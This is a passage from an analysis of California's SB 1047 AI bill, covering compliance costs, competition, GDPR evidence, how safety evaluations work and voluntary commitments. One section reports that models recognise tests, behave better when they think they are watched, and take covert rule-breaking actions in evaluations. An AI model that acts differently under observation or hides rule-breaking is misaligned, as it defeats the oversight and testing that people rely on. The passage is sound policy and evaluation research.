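Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and a founder of the data company Databricks, opposed the bill and predicted that if it passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American models within a year. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports his prediction and notes that three of the top six open models were already Chinese. The bill failed, and many of the strongest open models now come from China anyway, so SB 1047 might have hastened the change but could not have been its main cause.

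The bill also had some benefits for startups. It would have stopped large laboratories from using contracts to shift liability to small customers. Startups could have read the published protocols and audit reports before choosing a model to build on. CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, might have given them cheaper computing, but this was the least certain benefit because it depended on the legislature funding the cluster in a budget. Engine supported the idea of CalCompute but preferred a separate bill for it.

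### Would the bill have protected incumbents?

A fixed cost is a bigger burden on a smaller project. The table compares two training runs, using the illustrative annual costs.

| Annual compliance cost | Share of a $100 million training run | Share of a $1 billion training run |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | 1.5 percent | 0.15 percent |
| $5 million | 5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| $20 million | 20 percent | 2 percent |

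A larger developer would probably have paid somewhat more to comply, but not ten times more. The Future Society estimates that compliance costs rise from about €0.8 million to €1.4 million as training compute rises a hundredfold, from 10^24 to 10^26 operations. Opponents were right that the smallest covered developers would have carried the heaviest burden relative to their size.

The advantage to incumbents still looks modest unless the true cost of compliance was near the top of the table. A challenger needs $100 million for computing before the bill applies to it, a far higher barrier than another $5 million for a year's compliance. If the price of computing halves every 2.1 years, the cost of a $100 million run falls by $5 million in about eight weeks, so a year's compliance is roughly as burdensome as having to train two months earlier. Compliance may also become cheaper. LawAI's *Automated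 Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile transparency reports and watch for incidents, which would reduce the fixed costs that favor large firms. But developers would still have to pay for security and lawyers.

A developer just above the bill's cost threshold could also avoid the bill entirely, along with the cost of complying, by cutting a planned training run from, say, $104 million to $99 million. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used, the smaller run would increase the model's average error by less than 1 percent, which is too little for researchers to detect reliably.

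The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) and other opponents, made a complaint that contradicts the moat argument. It objected that a company that trained a model above the threshold would be "regulated in perpetuity", while a competitor that trained a similar model six months later might escape regulation because computing had become cheaper. On the same price trend, a run that cost $110 million would cost about $93 million six months later, and only the first company would have to hire an auditor. This favours companies that follow the leaders, but it doesn't help a startup that wants to overtake them, because the startup would have to train at the frontier and pay current prices.

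Critics also suspected that the leading AI companies wanted the bill because it would keep rivals out. But Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it. An Assembly analysis listed Google as opposed unless the bill changed, IBM as opposed outright and Meta as having "concerns". Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". OpenAI came out against it in August. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI, so if they had expected the bill to protect the leading developers from competition, they would have had a financial reason not to oppose it.

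This is strong evidence against the suspected motive. Companies seldom lobby against a law that they expect to make them richer.

Large companies' opposition to SB 1047 is limited evidence about the bill's effects on competition, because a law can cost every company money and still hurt small ones more. Suppose compliance cut an incumbent's annual profit from $1 billion to $990 million and a challenger's from $20 million to $10 million. Both would have reason to oppose the law, but only the challenger might go out of business. Large companies could also have had other reasons for opposing the bill. Meta wanted to keep publishing its models, and any of them might have feared that other states would copy California.

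Two developers did not fit the pattern. Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and Elon Musk, who owned xAI, endorsed it. Anthropic is the more plausible example of a company seeking protection from competitors, although it asked for changes that made the bill less demanding. xAI was still a challenger in 2024, so Musk would be expected to oppose a bill that protected established firms.

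### Would developers have left California?

Y Combinator's letter claimed that companies outside California would be "free from this burden" and that developers would therefore have a "massive incentive" to leave. Wiener replied that the bill, like the state's privacy law, applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. To avoid the bill's requirements, a developer would have had to give up its customers in the world's fifth-largest economy. Suppose a developer had $1 billion in annual sales, a tenth of them in California, and compliance cost it $5 million. Avoiding that cost would mean losing $100 million in sales.

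Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that nothing in the bill required a developer to do business in California, sell to Californians or have any other link to the state. This was correct, and it is also true of the final version, where the definitions of "developer" and "person" mention no place. Wiener was therefore describing a limit that he had not written into the bill. The lack of a limit is also inconsistent with Y Combinator's claim, because a law that applies regardless of location does not exempt developers outside California.

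The firm nevertheless concluded that developers could avoid the bill by moving, reasoning that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders. Even under that presumption, a court would probably have treated selling access to Californians as conduct inside the state, so the law would have applied largely as Wiener said. Moving might have helped more with the duties that applied before training, since a company training a model in Texas could have argued that California had no authority over that work. Constitutional limits on a state's reach would have affected both arguments.

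A company can also withhold its products without relocating. Andreessen Horowitz noted that Apple and Meta had recently held back AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. This is better evidence than the threat to relocate because it had already happened. But the regulation that held Apple back was a competition law for very large technology companies, unrelated to testing models for catastrophic risks.

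The evidence on how strongly California attracts technology companies was mixed. Andreessen Horowitz cited figures showing that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, and that Apple, HP and Tesla had moved their headquarters or built major sites elsewhere. But according to Bloomberg Law, Bay Area AI companies raised more than $27 billion in 2023, over half of the world's venture funding for AI startups. Investors and engineers gather there partly to be near each other, and a few million dollars in compliance costs would be unlikely to outweigh that advantage.

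Wiener also recalled that technology companies had predicted an exodus when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that it never came. That is evidence against the most dramatic forecasts, but weaker evidence about smaller effects, such as founders who start their companies in Texas instead and so are never counted as leaving. NVCA argued more cautiously that California depends so heavily on capital gains taxes that even a slight migration of successful startups could hurt its budget.

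SB 53 has applied to frontier developers in California since January 2026, but investment totals and company moves since then are a weak test of these predictions. SB 53 is lighter than SB 1047, with no duty of reasonable care, ban on release or compulsory audit, so developers may have stayed only because its duties were too light to make them leave. Leaving California has also become less useful. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts New York's RAISE Act and bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts among the state measures that share SB 53's main priorities. Demand for AI also affects investment so strongly that the effect of one state's disclosure law would be hard to detect in the totals.

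### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The closest case with measured effects is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018 with strict rules on personal data and fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture funding in Europe and the United States before and after that date. According to the early results reported in MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*, the number of European deals fell by 17.6 percent relative to American deals, and the money raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. Among companies up to three years old, the number of deals fell by 19 percent.

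The estimated effect varies between versions of the analysis. DCI, a research group that published another report on the subject by Jia and Wagman, gives a 26.1 percent fall in the number of monthly deals and a 33.8 percent fall in their average size, and warns that the long-run effect is unclear. The *Marketing Science* article, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, covered less than a year of enforcement and again found that newer companies suffered most, along with those that handled data or sold to consumers. A later working paper by Jia and colleagues, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), used nearly 100,000 deals. ITIF (2025), a technology policy institute, summarises its main result as a 13 percent reduction in American venture investment in the EU.

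These comparisons can overstate how much investment disappeared. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals a month, and the law leads investors to move five of them from Europe to America. Europe then has 95 deals and America has 105, so Europe has lost almost 10 percent relative to America although the total has not changed. California would still lose any investment that moved elsewhere, which is what opponents of SB 1047 feared.

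There is also evidence that regulation can protect large firms from competition. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, describes a study by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg of the outside technology vendors that websites use. After the GDPR, websites used fewer vendors, concentration among the vendors rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained most. That result doesn't depend on whether Google wanted the GDPR, so the lobbying record on SB 1047 can't settle how the bill would have affected competition.

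The GDPR is a poor guide to how much harm SB 1047 would have done, however, because it harmed young European companies by regulating them directly, and SB 1047 would have directly regulated almost no young Californian companies. Even a two-person startup with a mailing list has duties under the GDPR. California's own privacy law is narrower but still covers about 52,000 businesses, according to the official estimate that Rinehart cites. SB 1047 would have covered a handful of developers at first.

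Part of the European evidence counts against Wiener's argument. The GDPR binds companies that operate in the EU, including American ones, much as he said SB 1047 would bind developers that did business in California. By his reasoning, investors should have gained little by choosing American startups over European ones, yet they shifted toward American startups. A likely reason is that young companies find their first customers at home, so European startups face European rules from the start, while American ones don't face them until they expand to Europe. That difference would matter less to a developer spending $100 million on a model, because it would likely sell the model across the country from the start.

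Uncertainty is the mechanism most likely to carry over to SB 1047. Jia and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that changing rules discourage investment by making a young company's returns harder to predict. The final bill did not let state officials lower the $100 million floor, but an investor who had read only the letters from Andreessen Horowitz or Chamber of Progress would have thought that it covered startups, and might have held back money because of duties that the bill did not impose.

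## Was AI safety science ready to support legal duties?

SB 1047 would have required developers to assess the models it covered and withhold any that still posed an unreasonable risk, but these duties depended on tests that researchers were still learning to do. In her letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Zoe Lofgren wrote that AI safety science was "still in its infancy". She doubted that the bill would protect the public, because she said developers had no standardised evaluations that could reliably show that a system could cause a critical harm.

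The same premise supports the objection that such a duty would be unfair. If two competent teams can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions, a developer's liability may depend arbitrarily on which team the judge believes.

Lofgren repeated the objection after the August amendments, in a letter to the Assembly's speaker that she wrote with Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said that people in the field disagreed about its scope and definitions. One example they gave was the dispute over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They cited a statistical analysis which found that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. If a model's accuracy on each step of a ten-step task rises from 80 to 95 percent, the per-step score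 rises modestly, but the share of whole tasks it completes rises from 11 to 60 percent. The example supports their point about measurement, but it is less reassuring about danger, because an attack that needs all ten steps would succeed far more often.

### How testers look for a dangerous capability

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help someone attack a water company.

1. Testers describe a route to the harm and pick out the steps that stop most attackers today, such as finding an unknown flaw in the software that runs the pumps.
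2. They build tasks that stand in for those steps, for instance a copy of similar software with flaws planted in it.
3. They try to get the model's best performance by removing its refusals, giving it tools and allowing many attempts. Researchers call this elicitation.
4. They score the results and compare them with a baseline, such as what experts achieve, or what novices achieve without the model.
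5. They check the score against a level chosen in advance, above which the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back. They may then test the safeguards too.

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. If a model finds a particular flaw in 5 percent of its attempts, a tester who lets it try once will probably see it fail. An attacker who lets it try 50 times has a 92 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.95^50). Better tools or further training may also raise the 5 percent success rate, and testers can't prove that they have found the most effective tools or training.

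The tasks can also be poor proxies for the harm. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems on which expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent. Yet in that summer's laboratory trial, novices with access to leading models had no clear advantage in completing the core tasks. The written test suggested more danger than the trial did, but neither measured what a trained biologist could do with the same help.

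### Models that recognise a test

Some evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. They are relevant to SB 1047 because the bill covered harm from models acting with little supervision. The results are informative only if the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use in 746 records of conversations and coding sessions. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the closed developers did better than its predecessors.

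Some models that can spot a test when asked also do so unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in its tests for scheming. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These figures are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

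Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that a training method cut o3's rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in their tests. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being evaluated, and experiments showed that this belief made it behave better. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement would disappear in real use.

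By 2026 the problem had stopped one assessment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intended. The model had mentioned so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's analysis, quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, suggested that the model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it did not say so.

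Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can partly overcome this problem. They can find the internal signals associated with recognising a test, suppress them and see whether the model's behaviour changes. SB 1047 entitled auditors to unredacted materials "as necessary", but did not specify whether that included this kind of access.

Methods for measuring the problem are also immature. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's score by up to 0.08. They also found that records of real use seemed more or less test-like depending on which model had written them. If researchers ignore these effects, their errors can be larger than the differences between the models they are comparing.

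Tests of ability are harder to invalidate. If a model writes a working attack, it has the ability to do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. But a failure is ambiguous, because the model might have held back on purpose.

### Tests that have become too easy

The best models have also reached the limit of what many tests can measure. METR, a research organisation, rates a model by the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

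Developers run many safety tests but don't have enough hard ones. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, covers dangerous capabilities, sabotage, honesty, the strength of safeguards and much else. But *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that the model, using an experimental set-up, made a program run 427 times faster on a task where the threshold was 100 times. The company had associated a 300-fold gain with about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions to judge that the model fell short of the company's threshold for autonomous research. The companion commentary, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, objects that a developer whose model passes every test for an ability should either presume that the model has it or find better tests.

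That is the right response to a test with a ceiling. A model that answers everything correctly has shown at least that much ability, and its developer can add safeguards accordingly. Evaluations are much better at showing that a dangerous ability is present than that it is absent. This matters for SB 1047 because some of its duties required only evidence that such an ability was present.

### Did the bill depend on guidance that did not exist?

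Lofgren wrote that the bill required companies to "adhere" to voluntary guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that did not yet exist. Gandhi replied that the bill contained no such requirement and that NIST had published guidance in July.

He was right about the requirement. Under the California Legislature's final text, a developer "shall consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance from NIST, its AI Safety Institute, the state's Government Operations Agency and other reputable bodies. Lofgren's wording better fit the bill as introduced, which required developers to implement "covered guidance". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that term included guidance from NIST and from the planned Frontier Model Division.

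Each side was partly right about whether the guidance existed. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener cited NIST's July document on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models but acknowledged that it was a draft. The draft advised developers to anticipate misuse, measure the risk, protect the model from theft and manage the risk before release. It set no score at which a model became too dangerous, so developers could not tell from it when they had done enough.

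The word "consider" therefore means that developers would not have had to obey unwritten rules, contrary to what critics charged. But developers still could not have been sure of complying, because even a company that followed every recommendation could have lost in court.

### Does immature science make a flexible standard fairer?

Gandhi also replied that the bill required only reasonable care. Courts judge such care by what a developer could have known at the time, so a company that released a model in 2025 would not have been at fault for failing to use a method invented in 2026.

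A flexible standard is fairer than a fixed test would have been. If the legislature had written a particular benchmark into the law in 2024, leading models might have reached the maximum score within two years, and developers could have kept complying with a test that no longer measured anything. A flexible standard would have required more effort from developers as methods improved.

It is also less predictable. Suppose one company lets its model try each task 10 times, while its rivals have begun to allow 200. The first company may have fallen below the standard without realising it. Court decisions usually make such standards clearer over time, but with only a handful of developers and few lawsuits, that might have taken California's courts many years. The state's guidance, which could have included more specific requirements, was not due until January 2027.

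The uncertainty seems tolerable for testing, since a developer in doubt could run more tests and record its reasons. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk is harder to defend. It made no exception for careful developers, and more testing might never have settled whether a risk was unreasonable, so even a careful developer might not have known whether it could legally release its model.

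### Would waiting have produced better standards?

Wiener also argued that legislators who insist on completely clear standards before acting will never act. Gandhi added that the bill would give developers a reason to improve safety research. A company that has to defend its tests to an auditor and possibly a judge has more reason to pay for good ones.

Lofgren wanted "further study", not complete clarity, so Wiener's version exaggerates her position. She was also in a position to promote that study. On 11 September 2024, her committee took up nine bills, listed in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills* (2024). Two of them, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act and the AI Development Practices Act, were meant to expand NIST's work on the subject. Neither became law before that Congress ended. The science Lofgren wanted first therefore had no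 deadline, which is the practical weakness of asking a state to wait for it.

Still, evaluation methods improved after the veto. Developers had commercial reasons to test their models, the British government funded its own institute, and the EU was preparing binding rules. Legal duties probably speed up the development of standards, but other things do too.

### Auditors without agreed criteria

Andreessen Horowitz applied Lofgren's objection to audits, arguing in its letter that without "standardized metrics and benchmarks", they would be difficult for both auditors and the companies they audited.

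How much this mattered depends on what the auditor was checking. SB 1047 required the developer's safety protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. If the protocol called for 200 attempts at each task, an auditor could count the attempts in the records without needing an agreed theory of AI risk.

But the audit had to cover compliance with all the developer's safety duties, including the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An auditor can't judge compliance with those requirements by checking whether a company followed its own plan, because the plan may be poor. A financial auditor can use published accounting standards, but an AI auditor in 2024 could consult only other companies' practices and a federal draft. The firm's objection is therefore sound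 for this part of the audit.

The timetable made the problem worse, because annual audits were to begin on 1 January 2026 but the state had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for them. For up to a year, auditors would have had to follow "best practices for auditors" in a profession that hardly existed. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that would have started audits in 2028, after the rules were due. Keeping that date would have answered much of this objection.

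### What has matured since 2024

NIST published a second draft of its misuse guidance in January 2025. That June, the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its mission. SB 1047 would have required California's guidance and audit rules to be consistent with the institute's, so the state would have depended on a federal body whose priorities changed within a year of the vote.

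The EU went further with its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Its safety chapter addresses weak elicitation by requiring developers to test their most advanced models with enough effort to match what likely attackers could manage. Developers must normally bring in independent evaluators, although the code excuses those that have searched for qualified ones and found none. The code's rules on testing are fairly detailed, but it has much less detailed rules on how to judge the results, and developers still define for themselves which risks are acceptable.

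The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February, was less encouraging about the tests themselves. It warned that pre-release results do not reliably predict how a model will perform after release, and that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Although procedures had improved since 2024, there was less reason to assume that a model would behave the same way in use as it did in tests.

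In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power and railways have long relied on them. For an AI model, the argument might be that it can't carry out a certain attack, or that it can but the safeguards will stop it. The developer has to write down each inference, which helps a reviewer see where evidence is missing but doesn't supply that evidence. Li and colleagues point out that any safety case based on a test the model can recognise as a test must allow for the possibility that the model will behave differently in use.

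Legislatures have meanwhile turned their attention to auditors. Illinois enacted an audit law, SB 315, in 2026, and California enacted two, SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 began as a bill to make AI auditors enrol with the state. The 2025 version of SB 813 called for the Attorney General to designate private bodies to certify AI developers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a body applying for the role had to explain how it would deal with developers that broke the rules after certification and, if it planned to use outside firms to evaluate models, how it would train and certify those firms.

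That plan addressed the lack of agreed criteria by creating organisations to write them. The risk, as with credit ratings, was that certifiers competing for customers might become lenient. The laws suggest that Andreessen Horowitz had identified a real gap, since lawmakers were still building an auditing profession two years after SB 1047 would have required one. They don't show that the gap has closed, because lawmakers can create a register of auditors much faster than enough people can learn to test a frontier model.

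### A law that generates evidence

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom convened a working group after the veto to design a framework for regulating frontier models. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, treated the shortage of evidence as a problem the law could correct. It favoured public disclosure of safety practices, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and third-party assessment. One of its historical examples was the tobacco industry, which knew its product was dangerous long before the public did.

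If outsiders can't measure the risk because developers hold the models and the test results, leaving developers alone will not produce the missing evidence. This is a better answer to Lofgren than the claim that the science was ready. She and Eshoo accepted part of this reasoning, since they welcomed the public reporting that the August amendments added to SB 1047.

The bill included some of what the working group later recommended. It would have required developers to keep their detailed test records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. But developers would not have had to publish those records, so some of the evidence might not have become public.

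SB 53 follows the report more closely. According to its digest, a large developer must publish a description of its approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices into its safety framework. SB 1047 would have required developers only to "consider" such guidance, and it is hard to verify whether a developer has done so. Outsiders can check and criticise a published description, even while the standards are unfinished.

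Gathering evidence takes time, however, and developers keep releasing models in the meantime. An open-weight release can't be reversed if the evidence later shows that the model is dangerous.

### Which duties could the science of 2024 support?

| Duty in SB 1047 | What compliance depended on | Could the science of 2024 support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model's weights | Cybersecurity practice | Yes, except against the most capable states |
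| Write a protocol and keep test records | Accurate record-keeping | Yes |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Threat descriptions, tasks and elicitation | Yes, as a duty to look for them |
| Have an auditor check that the protocol was followed | Access to records | Yes |
| Have an auditor judge whether the protocol was good enough | Agreed criteria | Only for obvious failures |
| Withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk | An estimate of the remaining risk | Only in clear cases |

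A 2024 RAND study concluded that developers could not yet protect model weights from the most capable nation-states without government help. SB 1047 would have required "reasonable" protections, so it would not have obliged developers to provide security beyond their ability.

The last duty was much harder to meet than the duty to test. Suppose testers send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and its safeguards stop every one. By a standard approximation, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in a thousand. If attackers make 20,000 attempts a year, that rate still allows up to 20 successes on average. The calculation also assumes that attackers' requests resemble the testers', although attackers will look for ones that the testers missed. To conclude that the remaining risk was reasonable, the developer would have to know how many of those successes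 would lead to a disaster, and nobody could measure that.

Lofgren's objection is therefore valid against a confident finding that a model's risk is reasonable, but not against the duties to test, document and secure the model, which would have made up most of a developer's work under the bill.

Even on the release ban, supporters can fairly reply that a company releasing a powerful model has already judged the risk acceptable on the same poor evidence, whether or not a law requires it to. The legislature could have made that judgment easier to review by banning release only if the developer had found a dangerous ability in testing and lacked adequate safeguards, or had not done the tests. Using the science available in 2024, a court could have decided whether either condition was met.

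## Did the bill only make voluntary commitments binding?

Before the legislature voted on SB 1047, the leading developers had publicly promised to test their models for severe risks, so supporters concluded that the bill asked for little new. In July 2024, Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that the large laboratories "have already publicly committed to perform this safety testing", and he gave OpenAI the same answer when it publicly opposed the bill in August. According to Kohler and Klaus, supporters saw the bill as formalising promises that most developers had made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

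Wiener also wrote that promises were not enough because they "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures". This is in tension with his first claim. If companies were sure to keep their promises, the law would have achieved little, though at little cost to them. It would have mattered most when a company wanted to break its promises, which is also when complying would have been expensive.

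### What the companies had promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included protecting unreleased model weights, publishing safety reports, and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its faults. SB 1047 did not include some of the commitments, such as watermarking AI-generated images.

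The July 2023 voluntary commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. If "current" meant July 2023, the commitments would have applied to nearly every model that SB 1047 covered. If the frontier moved with each release, a company could have trained a $150 million model slightly weaker than its rival's, and these commitments would not have applied to it.

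Sixteen companies signed a second set of promises in May 2024, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the core of such frameworks "if-then commitments", meaning that the developer takes certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability.

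The table compares these promises with the final text of SB 1047.

| Duty in SB 1047 | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Already promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for severe risks before release | Internal and external red-teaming | Assess risks before deployment | Yes |
| Protect the weights | Limit access, store securely, watch for insider threats | Robust controls for unreleased weights | Yes |
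| Write and publish a safety protocol | Publish safety procedures and test results | Publish a safety framework | Yes |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Nothing | Do not develop or deploy it, "in the extreme" | Yes, but by the company's own threshold |
| Follow the protocol as written | Nothing | Adhere to the commitments and assign responsibility | More vaguely |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | "Work toward" sharing information on risks | Share details with governments "as appropriate" | More vaguely |
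| Hire an independent auditor every year | Outside experts help with red-teaming | Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | No |
| Give the Attorney General the unredacted protocol and audit report | Nothing | Share details with governments "as appropriate" | No, not as a right of access |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | Nothing | Nothing | No |
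| Face penalties and court orders | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Check customers who rent large computing clusters | Nothing | Nothing | No |

Wiener was therefore right about testing, which his letter mentioned, but his argument does not extend to the whole bill, since half the duties in the table were new. The audit was new even for the most safety-conscious developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three developers' policies set conditions for halting development but included only an intention to explore third-party oversight.

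In one respect, the companies had promised more than the bill required. The Seoul signatories agreed not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. SB 1047 banned releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but it did not ban training one. However, each company chose its own threshold and judged whether a model had crossed it. Under the bill, a court could have made that judgment, so developers would have had less control even where the bill's duties matched their promises.

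### Would keeping a promise by law have cost nothing?

A company can revise a voluntary commitment more easily than it can escape a legal duty. The Seoul signatories said their approaches "may evolve in the future" and promised to publish their reasons for any changes. SB 1047 would also have let developers revise their protocols, if they published any important change within 30 days and sent it to the Attorney General. But the revised protocol would still have had to meet the standard of reasonable care.

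Suppose a developer's protocol requires six weeks of testing by hand, and its researchers then find an automated test that works better and takes one week. Under a voluntary commitment, the company could switch at once and explain later, but under the bill it would first have had to follow the protocol's own procedure for amendments, a modest burden. Critics' larger worry, as Kohler and Klaus describe it, was that audits and annual statements would fix the methods of a young field too early. A developer might keep using a test that its auditor had accepted, even after finding a better one.

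The bill would also have created a legal risk for companies that made sincere mistakes. A company that breaks a promise to the White House faces criticism and perhaps a claim that it deceived consumers. The final bill dropped the threat of perjury, but the Attorney General could have brought a civil suit without alleging that a developer had lied. A developer that tested its model honestly but missed a dangerous ability might have had to defend its methods in court.

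The maximum civil penalty for a first violation was $15 million for a model that cost $150 million in computing to train. A careful developer that saw a 2 percent chance each year of paying that after an honest mistake would have an expected cost of $300,000 a year, before legal fees and any damages. This is small compared with the cost of training, but a developer would not face it under a voluntary commitment.

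For developers that had made no voluntary commitments, every duty in the bill would have been new. xAI signed the Seoul commitments but is not among the 16 companies that made the White House commitments, and a laboratory founded after May 2024 would have had no commitments unless it chose to make some. This weakens the claim that the bill required little, but it also strengthens the case for a law, because voluntary commitments cover only the companies willing to make them.

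Finally, companies may promise less if they expect legislators to turn every promise into a duty. The worry is reasonable in general, but these companies had plenty of warning that binding rules might follow. The White House called its commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. In the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the commitments. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

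Companies kept making promises after California nearly enacted SB 1047. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks by November 2025, and more than half of them had announced theirs that year. The Seoul deadline probably explains much of the increase, so the figures can't show that the bill had no effect on what companies were willing to put in writing.

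### Had the companies kept their word?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence that, by the end of 2024, each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13 percent.

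The average includes subjects such as watermarking and privacy, so it is a poor measure of how companies treated catastrophic risk. Scores were often lower on the subjects closest to SB 1047. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for every risk on the White House list. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, although some of them do little model development. Wang and colleagues give the average for weight security as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only the lower figure fits the individual scores they describe, which are two thirds for three companies, zero for eleven and in between for the other two.

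A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Two researchers scored every answer separately and initially disagreed on 117 of the 480, partly because the wording of the commitments left it unclear what the companies had promised. To make such promises enforceable, a legislature would have had to decide what they meant, which is another reason why the bill could not simply restate them.

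The Seoul commitments had a clearer test, because each company had to publish a framework by a deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 eventual signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. Many commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

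Legislators had less evidence when they voted in 2024, but they had some. Four developers had agreed to let the British government's safety institute test models before release, but three had not yet provided access, according to an April 2024 Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

This record supports Wiener's case for a law more than his claim that the law would require little of companies. A company that had not protected its model weights as promised would have had to start spending money to do so.

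### Competition and Anthropic's pause pledge

Competition can push companies to break their promises even if they would all prefer that everyone kept them. Suppose two developers each earn $1 billion a year, and either could take $200 million in sales from the other by skipping two months of safety tests. Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. But if both skip them, neither gains any sales, and the public gets two untested models.

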